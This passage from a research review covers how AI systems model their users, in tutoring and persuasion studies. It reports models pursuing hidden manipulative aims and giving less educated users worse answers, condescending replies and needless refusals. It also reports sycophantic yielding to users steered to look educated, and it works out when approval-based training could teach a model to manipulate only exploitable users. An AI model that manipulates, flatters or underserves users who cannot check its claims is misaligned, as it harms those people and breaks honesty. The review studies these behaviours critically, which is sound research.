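Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam than the comparison group. That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The difference was between three and four points out of 100, and the comparison group averaged 32. The main analysis left out final-year students, for whom the algorithm started late. With them included, the effect was about 0.11 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. The Hechinger Report points out that all the students were volunteers.

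This design separates the effect of choosing problems adaptively from the effect of the rest of the tutor, but it doesn't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the rule that uses it. Students in the adaptive group got harder problems on average, and a simple rule that raised the difficulty after each success might have worked as well. Chung and colleagues use a pilot study to argue that difficulty doesn't explain the gain, but that analysis had only 28 students. The adaptive group also spent longer practising the same number of problems, and the extra time and attempts statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain.

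Earlier trials give mixed results. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons involving adaptive teaching. By this report's count, eight of them compared students' test scores under adaptive teaching with scores under a sequence set by a person or a simple rule. Adaptive teaching did significantly better in two, had mixed results in one and made no significant difference in five. Its results were better in comparisons with random sequences, which are easier to beat.

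These eight trials each had between 69 and 400 students, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 1,400. Most could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in Taipei. Larger trials of Cognitive Tutor, the algebra program that uses BKT, found mixed results among 18,700 high-school students and no significant effect among 6,800 younger students. In those trials the program replaced a whole curriculum, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the knowledge estimate.

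### Deciding how much to explain

A doctor and a patient could both ask a chatbot how to tell whether follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer, has turned into an aggressive one. The doctor can use a dense answer about symptoms and imaging, but the patient may first need to know what a lymphoma is. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a simulator that tests whether assistants give the right amount of information.

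KnowSim divides the answer to a question into about 10 to 30 concepts and records which ones a person needs to understand before others. Each simulated user starts at one of four levels on each concept: unaware, struggling, partly understood or well known. A novice knows 10% of the concepts well and is unaware of half, while an advanced user knows 80% well. A language model writes the user's messages to fit these levels.

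After each reply from the assistant, the simulator updates what the user knows:

- A good explanation raises a concept by one level. A brief mention can only raise it from unaware to struggling.
- A concept can't rise above a limit set by the concepts it depends on.
- If the reply contains too much, the user absorbs only part of it. Each concept adds to a load L, with unfamiliar concepts adding most. Above a capacity C, the simulator multiplies progress by 1 / (1 + ((L − C)/C)²).
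- Users never forget anything during a conversation.

For a problem with 14 concepts, the capacity is 8. If a reply mentions six concepts the user is unaware of (1.75 each) and four the user is struggling with (1 each), the load is 14.5. Progress then falls to 60% of a level per explained concept, so the user needs another explanation to move up a level.

Lee and colleagues used KnowSim to test nine assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For novices, 65% of the concepts the assistants explained were wasted, because the user lacked the background (37%) or the reply was overloaded (28%). Advanced users already knew 89% of the explained concepts well.

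The direction of these errors is plausible, but the percentages depend heavily on the simulator's settings. Advanced users start out knowing 80% of the concepts and can't forget any, so an assistant that picked concepts at random would also be redundant at least 80% of the time. The share lost to overload depends on a capacity the researchers chose.

They also compared KnowSim with 705 conversations between real people and assistants, looking at pairs of assistants or teaching styles for which people's ratings or test results clearly differed. KnowSim ranked the same one higher as the human data did in 53 of 72 comparisons (74%), while guessing would give 50%. Agreement was highest for novices. But on ratings of overall quality, the only measure that simpler simulators could also produce, KnowSim matched people's ratings in 17 of 22 comparisons, and a simulator that didn't update the user's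 knowledge matched them in 16. This is little evidence that tracking knowledge makes the rankings more accurate.

The real conversations also show what the simulator leaves out. In one part of the study, advanced users scored lower on average after the conversations than before, which can't happen to simulated users because they never forget or get confused. Simulated users worked through 71% to 78% of the concepts in a mathematics problem, while real users covered about half. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that KnowSim doesn't properly model boredom and frustration either. And because the researchers set each simulated user's starting knowledge, the simulator doesn't solve the problem of estimating what a real person already knows.

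Real users' ratings aren't a good substitute for measuring what they learned. Among 123 people who did the mathematics tasks, those who rated the conversations more highly tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27). A company that adjusts explanations to please users could therefore teach them less.

### Explaining a particular mistake

A tutor that identifies a student's mistake can explain that mistake instead of giving everyone the same explanation. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether this helps. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems and randomly assigned each person one of four types of feedback: the correct answer, a general explanation, the general explanation plus a language model's explanation of the person's error, or a conversation in which the model asked guiding questions.

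Adding an explanation of people's own errors to the general explanation made no reliable difference to their test scores. This is a fairly direct test of fitting an explanation to an error, although the general explanation may have made the personal one redundant. Neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing the correct answer.

On questions similar to the practice problems, people who received guiding questions scored nine percentage points higher than people who received explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations and barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The guided group did no better on the two other test questions. Their practice also took 13 minutes instead of about seven, so the benefit may come from extra practice rather than a better diagnosis. Asher and colleagues didn't include a group that spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

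One conversation shows why a single answer may not be enough to identify a mistake. A rectangular yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side, so the right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which could mean they had forgotten a side. When the tutor asked about a yard without a gate, the participant gave the right equation and explained that they had removed the whole side because of the gate. The tutor could then ask whether the gate took up the entire side.

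### Tutors without a separate estimate

Chatbots can help people learn without a purpose-built model of what each learner knows. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without access to AI tools such as ChatGPT. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The trial only compared students with and without access, so it can't show whether the chatbot adapted to anyone. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain concepts, so they decided for themselves what they needed to know.

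School students may not do this. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gain in mathematics was only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. If a tutor responds only when students ask, even a perfect estimate of what they know is of little use.

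Practice time can matter more than how a system uses its estimate of what a student knows. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial in which schools in India scheduled and supervised students' use of Khan Academy. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. Because students practiced so much more, the trial can't show how much Khan Academy's estimates of mastery contributed.

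Few studies of language-model tutors test the estimate. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined 88 such studies. Twenty explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Only ten of the 88 measured learning in real people, and one of those ten measured transfer to new material or delayed retention.

To isolate the estimate's effect, researchers could give two groups the same tutor and the same rule for choosing exercises, but choose each student's exercises in one group using an estimate of a different student's knowledge. If both groups learned equally well, matching exercises to each student's own estimate would not have helped.

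### Asking the user

The simplest alternative to estimating what users know is to ask them, which works best when their knowledge varies widely. Asking the person with the lymphoma question whether they have medical training would separate most doctors from most patients. In the Taipei trial, students who called themselves beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations from adaptive problems, while those who said they had experience gained almost nothing. The difference between the groups wasn't quite statistically significant, but it suggests that one survey question could identify many of the students who need adaptive practice.

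Asking works less well when people don't know what they are missing. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung makes this point about students who can't judge their own level and so can't ask a tutor the right question. Similarly, the owner of the smart ring could say accurately that they had no medical training, but they couldn't tell the chatbot that they had wrongly trusted the reading, because they didn't realize it.

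When explaining something, an assistant can often avoid the choice by giving a short answer and offering to explain particular terms. The doctor can ignore the offer, and the patient can ask what a lymphoma is. But the first answer should include any warning the user needs, such as that the ring is probably wrong.

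## Testing whether knowing the user makes persuasion stronger

A chatbot that infers that the smart-ring owner trusts the reading could use this to correct the mistake or to sell the owner a heart scan. Either would be personalised persuasion, which means fitting a message to information about the individual recipient. In the largest trial, such information accounted for only about a twentieth of the persuasive effect. Most of the evidence concerns information that people supplied about themselves rather than information that a model inferred.

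### Four versions of the same persuader

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of four versions of a persuader, all arguing for the same position:

- No information: the persuader receives only the topic and the position.
- Correct information: it also receives facts about the person, such as their test results or stated beliefs.
- False information: it receives another participant's facts, presented as this person's.
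- Inferred information: it receives its own estimate of the same facts, made from the person's earlier messages.

If a persuader changes more minds with correct information about users than with none, knowing the user helps, unless false information works just as well. In that case, the gain comes from something else, such as a warmer tone. The difference between the results with correct information and those with information the persuader inferred shows how much its mistakes about users reduce persuasion.

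All four versions need the same instructions, including any instruction to adapt to the person. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested the effect of such an instruction while preparing a study of chatbots that receive heart-rate data. Judges detected adaptation to the user's emotions in 99.6% of their judgements when the model had both the data and an instruction to use it, compared with 15.1% for the instruction alone, 2.8% for the data alone and 7.1% for neither. A trial that adds the data and the instruction together therefore can't show which of them changed people's minds.

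A persuader that starts a conversation knowing nothing about the user soon learns something, because people explain their views as they argue. A trial with live conversation therefore measures only the benefit of having information in advance, which may be much smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

Researchers should also confirm that the persuader used the information it received about the user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had people rate the personalisation of a small sample of advice conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.8 when the model had a profile of the user and 2.0 when it did not.

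### Demographic data in debates with GPT-4

In the best-known trial, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant. The trial didn't test false or inferred data.

GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no data (95% interval: 26.0% to 160.7%). The paper's other headline figure is 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive when the two opponents weren't equally persuasive. This looks like the same result in another form, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

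Neither figure measures the effect of the data alone, because the comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4. Measuring that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected this in *Author Correction* (2026). The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

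Other researchers had already drawn stronger conclusions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, noted that GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had personal information, and suggested that personalisation was crucial. But the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) based its sample size on the 81.2% figure, which it describes as the gain from personalisation.

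The trial was also too small to answer this question. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. An odds increase of 48.7% corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, and reliably detecting a difference that size requires about 325 people per version.

### Personalisation in a trial of 76,977 people

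*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

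They tested three ways of using information about the person:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further items, including age, party, political knowledge and confidence in the opinion.
- In the second and third, a separate model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how far opinions would move, picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies, with or without the same information.

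Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment. For comparison, telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, and two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

The two trials disagree less than their headlines suggest. To compare them, the odds ratio (OR) from the debates can be converted into standard deviations:

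d = ln(OR) × √3 / π

The corrected estimate is 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If political opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, Hackenburg and colleagues' effect of 0.43 points would be about 0.02 standard deviations. That falls inside the interval, so the debates couldn't distinguish an effect this small from a large one.

The effect may also really have differed between the two studies. The debates used an older model and other topics, and each side argued an assigned position in short rounds. Sociodemographic data may have been more useful in that setting. The UK conversations also averaged seven turns, so even a model given no information in advance had time to learn what the person thought. I would still give the larger trial far more weight, because it made the right comparison many times and found a small effect each time.

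Pooling studies doesn't yet settle whether personalisation makes persuasion stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders and found almost no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the 12 involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

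Other trials of personalised messages lack a generic version for comparison. Dalmiere and colleagues gave 835 people texts on ten political issues, and every text from a model was personalised. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, so personalisation doesn't guarantee persuasion, but the trial can't show whether it helped. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) matched advertisements to participants' personalities and found that participants liked the model's versions about as much as the human experts', but it didn't compare personalised advertisements with generic ones.

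### What wrong information costs

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) included posts tailored to false information about the reader, a condition that most trials leave out. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each person read six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

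In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. Falsely personalised posts raised the least, although the difference from generic posts wasn't significant for the model's posts alone or the human writers' posts alone. In the second experiment, correct personalisation increased donations, with posts receiving 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Falsely personalised posts received 11.0%, almost the same as generic ones.

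Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't explain the results for GPT-4.5, because they reused its posts from the first experiment. Chance may explain part of the change, particularly since the benefit of personalised posts over generic ones wasn't statistically significant for either type of writer alone.

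The harm from false information was much clearer in people's opinions of the model's posts. In both experiments, people liked the falsely personalised posts less than the generic ones and rated them less persuasive.

These results allow a rough calculation of how accurate a persuader has to be. Let g be the gain from a correct guess about the reader, l the loss from a wrong one, both compared with a generic message, and p the probability that the guess is correct. Personalising pays off on average when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, which means

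p > l / (g + l)

The second experiment gives very different thresholds depending on the outcome:

| Outcome | Generic | Correct | False | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated, all posts | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 4% |
| Likes and dislikes, model's posts (−1 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 86% |
| Persuasiveness rating, model's posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 | No accuracy is enough |

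A charity that cares only about today's donations could guess almost at random, but one that wants people to like its posts would need to guess right most of the time. These accuracy thresholds are imprecise because the gains for the model's posts were too small to distinguish from zero. The stakes were also tiny, since the gain of 2.6 percentage points in donations is about a quarter of a cent.

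Real mistakes would also differ from those in the experiment, where most or all of the traits were wrong. Chen and colleagues' dashboard identified its users' age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. If a system were that accurate on each of four independent traits, it would get all four right for 37% of people and all four wrong for about one in 400. Most messages would be partly wrong, and the donation experiments don't show how that would affect their persuasiveness.

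### Information the persuader inferred itself

Wei and colleagues' main study comes closest to testing persuasion based on an inference about the user. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received data on changes in the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not learn that the model was using this data until after the first two of their four conversations.

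In those first two, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without. Across all four, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

Those are large differences, but the comparison version lacked both the signals and the instructions. The chatbot also argued differently, with question marks in 68% of its replies when it had the signals and 92% when it didn't. An instruction to choose a tone might have made it more direct regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving it another participant's heart rate would test this. Wei and colleagues also didn't check whether the inferred emotional states were correct, and an emotional state isn't knowledge or belief.

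The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes another study in which a model used people's own history, this time to answer hostile Reddit users. Its replies were rated more likely than generic ones to bring the user back to civil discussion. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a change in users' behavior.

Hackenburg and colleagues' trial offers limited evidence on whether a model becomes more persuasive by learning about the person during the conversation. Models were significantly less persuasive when instructed either to draw out the person's views before arguing or to appeal to the person's core moral values than when simply instructed to be persuasive. This may be because listening uses up turns that the model could have used to present evidence.

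The table shows which versions of the persuader each trial included:

| Trial | No information | Correct information | False information | Inferred information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes | Demographics | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Opinions and reasons, some demographics | No | No |
| Caffier and colleagues | Yes | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Yes | No |
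| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Demographics, personality, values | No | No |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | No | Individual profile | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Emotional state |

None of the six studies gave the persuader a model's inferences about what the person knew or believed. Research on inferring expertise from conversation has so far mostly been separate from research on persuasion.

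An inference about a user would be most useful to a persuader if it helped predict what would change that user's mind. Shen and colleagues tested a related ability by having four models read a conversation and the person's initial rating of a belief, then predict the final rating on a 0–100 scale. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics, personality and values clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models.

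The predictions were also less accurate than those correlations suggest. GPT-4o was off by an average of 14.3 points, with or without the profile, and the other three models were off by 15.3 to 16.6. People's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have been about as accurate as most of the models.

### Following a belief turn by turn

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. These ratings can show when a persuader's information made a difference, which ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't. Their system, PersuasionTrace, sorted 84 of the records into two groups. People in one group of 44 ended up only about 4% of the scale closer to GPT-5's position, while those in the other group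 of 40 moved by about 44%, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back.

The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. But the spread is wide enough that a persuader might gain more from knowing whom to approach than from knowing how to word the message. A trial that assigns everyone a persuader wouldn't detect that advantage.

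PersuasionTrace doesn't test whether knowing the user makes persuasion stronger. In its "personalized" condition, participants chose a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job, but GPT-5 received no profile of them. Its method would still suit the four-version experiment. If advance information helped only with the first message or two, the turn-by-turn ratings would show the persuader without it catching up as the person talked.

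Running that experiment on simulated people would be cheaper but risky. Moore and colleagues found that a naive persuader could too easily sway an ordinary language model playing the person. Another model rated how human the records looked, giving these simulations 65 out of 100 and real people 80. A simulation that explicitly tracked related beliefs and updated them after each argument scored 81.

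### Answering a person's own reasons

The clearest case of persuasion fitted to a belief is a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people who believed conspiracy theories. The model responded to each person's own account of the theory and the evidence for it. For example, someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave needs to hear about the rod that held the flag out. A general defence of NASA would not address that reason.

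According to Caffier and colleagues' summary, the conversations reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that the study had no human persuaders for comparison. The result also doesn't show how much of the reduction came from answering each person's own reasons and how much from presenting good evidence.

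Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment gave some models the person's written reasons in advance and withheld them from others. Having the reasons in advance increased persuasion by less than one point. But the other models could still get the reasons from the conversation, and political opinions often depend on values as well as facts. A belief that depends on one mistaken claim may be easier to change once a persuader knows what that claim is.

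The same method could support false beliefs. A persuader that knows a person's reasons can work out which doubts it needs to remove, whether the claim it is arguing for is true or false. Shen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and a larger group whose title states the result: *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

Accurate claims may not be much more persuasive than inaccurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its persuasiveness didn't change significantly. That was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasiveness once they controlled for the total number of claims. In the conditions that persuaded people most, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with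 an average of 16%.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion can be harmless, even when it uses information about the person being persuaded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh, while manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

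A chatbot could personalise either kind. It could tell the smart-ring owner, "You trust the ring, so count your pulse and compare." Or it could mention that the owner lives alone and warn that waiting until tomorrow would be reckless. Both messages use information about the owner, but only the first helps them judge the claim.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model manipulates and, separately, how often people change their minds. They studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one version, also told it to use manipulative tactics.

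In the policy conversations, another model checked the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% without them. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments and supplements, though, the manipulative version did better on some measures.

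Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o about topics such as loneliness, investing or data privacy, and in some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief when the hidden aim was harmful. Yet eight of nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion did not correlate significantly with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

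The detectors may still work despite this result. Shen and colleagues compared the detectors' output with how much beliefs changed, in either direction, across both honest and manipulative conversations. Good advice can change a belief a great deal, and a manipulative message can fail, so even a perfect detector might show little correlation with that measure. A fairer test would be whether the detectors picked out the conversations with a harmful hidden aim.

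Lists of tactics have a different weakness, which is that they can miss simple falsehoods. For example, a chatbot could calmly tell the ring's owner that a reading of 20 is an early sign of a condition that only an expensive scan can detect. This would be manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition because it misrepresents the facts, but it needn't involve fear, guilt, urgency or any other tactic on their list.

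## Testing whether a model exploits what the user cannot check

A false claim about a heart rate of 20 is more likely to mislead the ring's owner than a cardiologist, who would recognise the mistake. A chatbot that responds differently to the two could give worse, flattering or false answers mainly to the people least able to notice. This would harm them whether or not anyone intended it, so testers should establish whether the answers differ before investigating why.

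### Changing the user but not the question

The basic test holds the question fixed and changes only the apparent user:

1. Choose questions with known right answers, and ask the model each one several times without any information about the user.
2. Ask them again with descriptions that differ in one trait, such as "I have a medical degree" and "I have no medical training".
3. Compare how often each user gets a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal, and whether the tone differs.

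A simpler explanation is no worse if it is correct and includes what the user needs. Tests should count errors and refusals separately, because a user may act on a confident false answer but at least knows to look elsewhere after a refusal.

How a test conveys the user's trait also affects the results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gave two small open models the same sentence-completion tasks on race, religion, gender and politics. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be a Black man, but fell almost to zero when the instruction imitated African American English. The study didn't test users' ability to check answers, and its imitation of the dialect was rather crude ("Yo, I'ma need some help"). Still, a test that states a trait outright may not predict how a model behaves when it infers the trait.

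### Users presented as less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran the fixed-question test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from the first half of 2024. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. A short first-person biography came before each question. In one experiment, they kept the hobbies and other details the same and changed only the person's education and country. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

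| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
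| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude's results fit the worry well. On the science questions, its accuracy was lower for less educated users than for educated ones, by about two percentage points for the American and more than 25 for the Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama did much worse on SciQ with each of these four biographies than with none, but it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one.

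Other biographies in the study produced more consistent gaps. With one set, GPT-4 lost two or three points on SciQ for less educated users, and Llama lost 12 to 15. But the biographies of educated users in that set came from real PhD students, while GPT-4 helped write those of less educated users, so differences in writing style may have contributed to the gaps.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed the refusals, they judged 44% of its responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In other cases, Claude said it didn't want to "guess and possibly mislead you", although it answered the same question correctly for someone else. These refusals treat users unequally,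 but withholding an answer for fear of misleading someone is hardly exploitation.

An earlier attempt to reproduce this kind of effect failed. In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*) gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, 750 hand-checked reasoning questions from "very educated" and "very uneducated" users. Accuracy was practically the same for both groups. With 750 questions, the test could easily miss a gap of two to four points in one model, but not one of 25 points. The large gap therefore probably depends on the type of question or on the combination of low education and foreign origin.

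Newer models don't consistently favour experts either. In spring 2026, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues posed as 12 different users and asked six commercial models about quitting smoking (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026). They checked each reply for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription medicines. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 2.7 facts for experts and 4.2 for novices.

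The models may have left out what an expert would already know. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that stating a relevant profession raises a model's internal "expertise" score. But a lung specialist who smokes may still want to hear about medicines, and the invented users also differed in job and smoking history.

All six models used phrases such as "talk to your doctor" more often with novices than with experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used them in 69% of replies to novices and 26% of replies to experts. Yousefi and colleagues describe this as redirecting people instead of answering them, but their software only searched for the phrases, so it also counted full answers that ended with that advice. The software didn't check whether the facts were right, so the study can't show whether novices or experts received more false information.

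### Giving way to an educated user

A small experiment seems to have found the opposite of what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. The blog post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes 1,000 conversations in which Llama-2-13B solved a school arithmetic problem correctly and the user insisted on a wrong answer. The author steered the model's activations towards representing the user as either more educated or less educated. In a follow-up, the model was wrong and the user was right.

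| Steering | Model gave up a right answer | Model accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards an educated user | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards a less educated user | 39% | 64% |

A random push of the same size made almost no difference.

These results need not conflict with the finding that the 2024 models gave less educated users worse answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured the first answer to a question, while the blog post measured what happened after an objection. A model could give an educated user a better first answer and still abandon it more readily when the user objects. Both patterns could come from a tendency to move towards what the user probably believes, if the model associates less education with common misconceptions. Nobody has tested that explanation by looking for both patterns in the same model.

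One commenter on the post argued that a coding assistant should defer more to a good programmer. That is reasonable when a claim is hard to check, but Llama could have redone the sum. Without steering, it accepted right corrections 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Steering towards an educated user reduced that difference to 2.5 points, so the model barely distinguished between them. Llama was less likely to accept the less educated user's mistakes, but that user also had more trouble correcting the model's.

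### Flattery and what the user seems to want

A model may also flatter people because it assumes they want reassurance. To study this, Cheng and colleagues developed their method of listing a model's assumptions. On questions such as "am I in the wrong?", "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of users.

The researchers then had models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants emotional support, wants information or is right. They trained probes on these scores and used the resulting directions to steer two Llama models. Answers became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information. This is good evidence that such assumptions can cause flattery, at least in those two models.

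The same steering had only small, inconsistent effects on factual questions and on the false-premise questions in Cancer-Myth. An assumption about what the ring's owner wants may therefore explain a soothing tone better than it explains a false statement about heart rates. Cheng and colleagues suggest that steering can't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks.

They trace the assumptions to training on conversations between people, who expect more comfort from each other than from AI. For questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of responses named emotional support or validation when the question was for a person, compared with 58% when it was for an AI system. But the two versions of the survey were also worded differently. In the human version, participants judged what someone else was seeking, while in the AI version they imagined asking the question themselves. A further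 comparison asked about the writer's intent in both versions and also found that people expected more information from AI.

### How approval could teach selective manipulation

Companies can train a model on its users' reactions, such as thumbs up and thumbs down. Each round of training makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the company then collects reactions to the new model for the next round. If some users approve of harmful answers, the model can learn to give those answers without anyone asking for them.

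It can also learn to give them only to those people. Suppose a share v of users is exploitable, and a harmful answer raises their approval by g but lowers everyone else's by l. A model that flags a share t of the exploitable users and wrongly flags a share f of the others gains approval overall when

vtg > (1 − v)fl, or t / f > (1 − v)l / (vg)

If 2% of users are exploitable, and the gain from manipulating one of them (g) equals the loss from trying to manipulate anyone else (l), then manipulation produces a net gain only when the share of exploitable users flagged (t) is more than 49 times the share of other users flagged (f). Flagging 90% of exploitable users and 1% of the others would meet this condition, but flagging 5% of the others would not. To gain from manipulating a small minority, a model therefore has to identify its members accurately.

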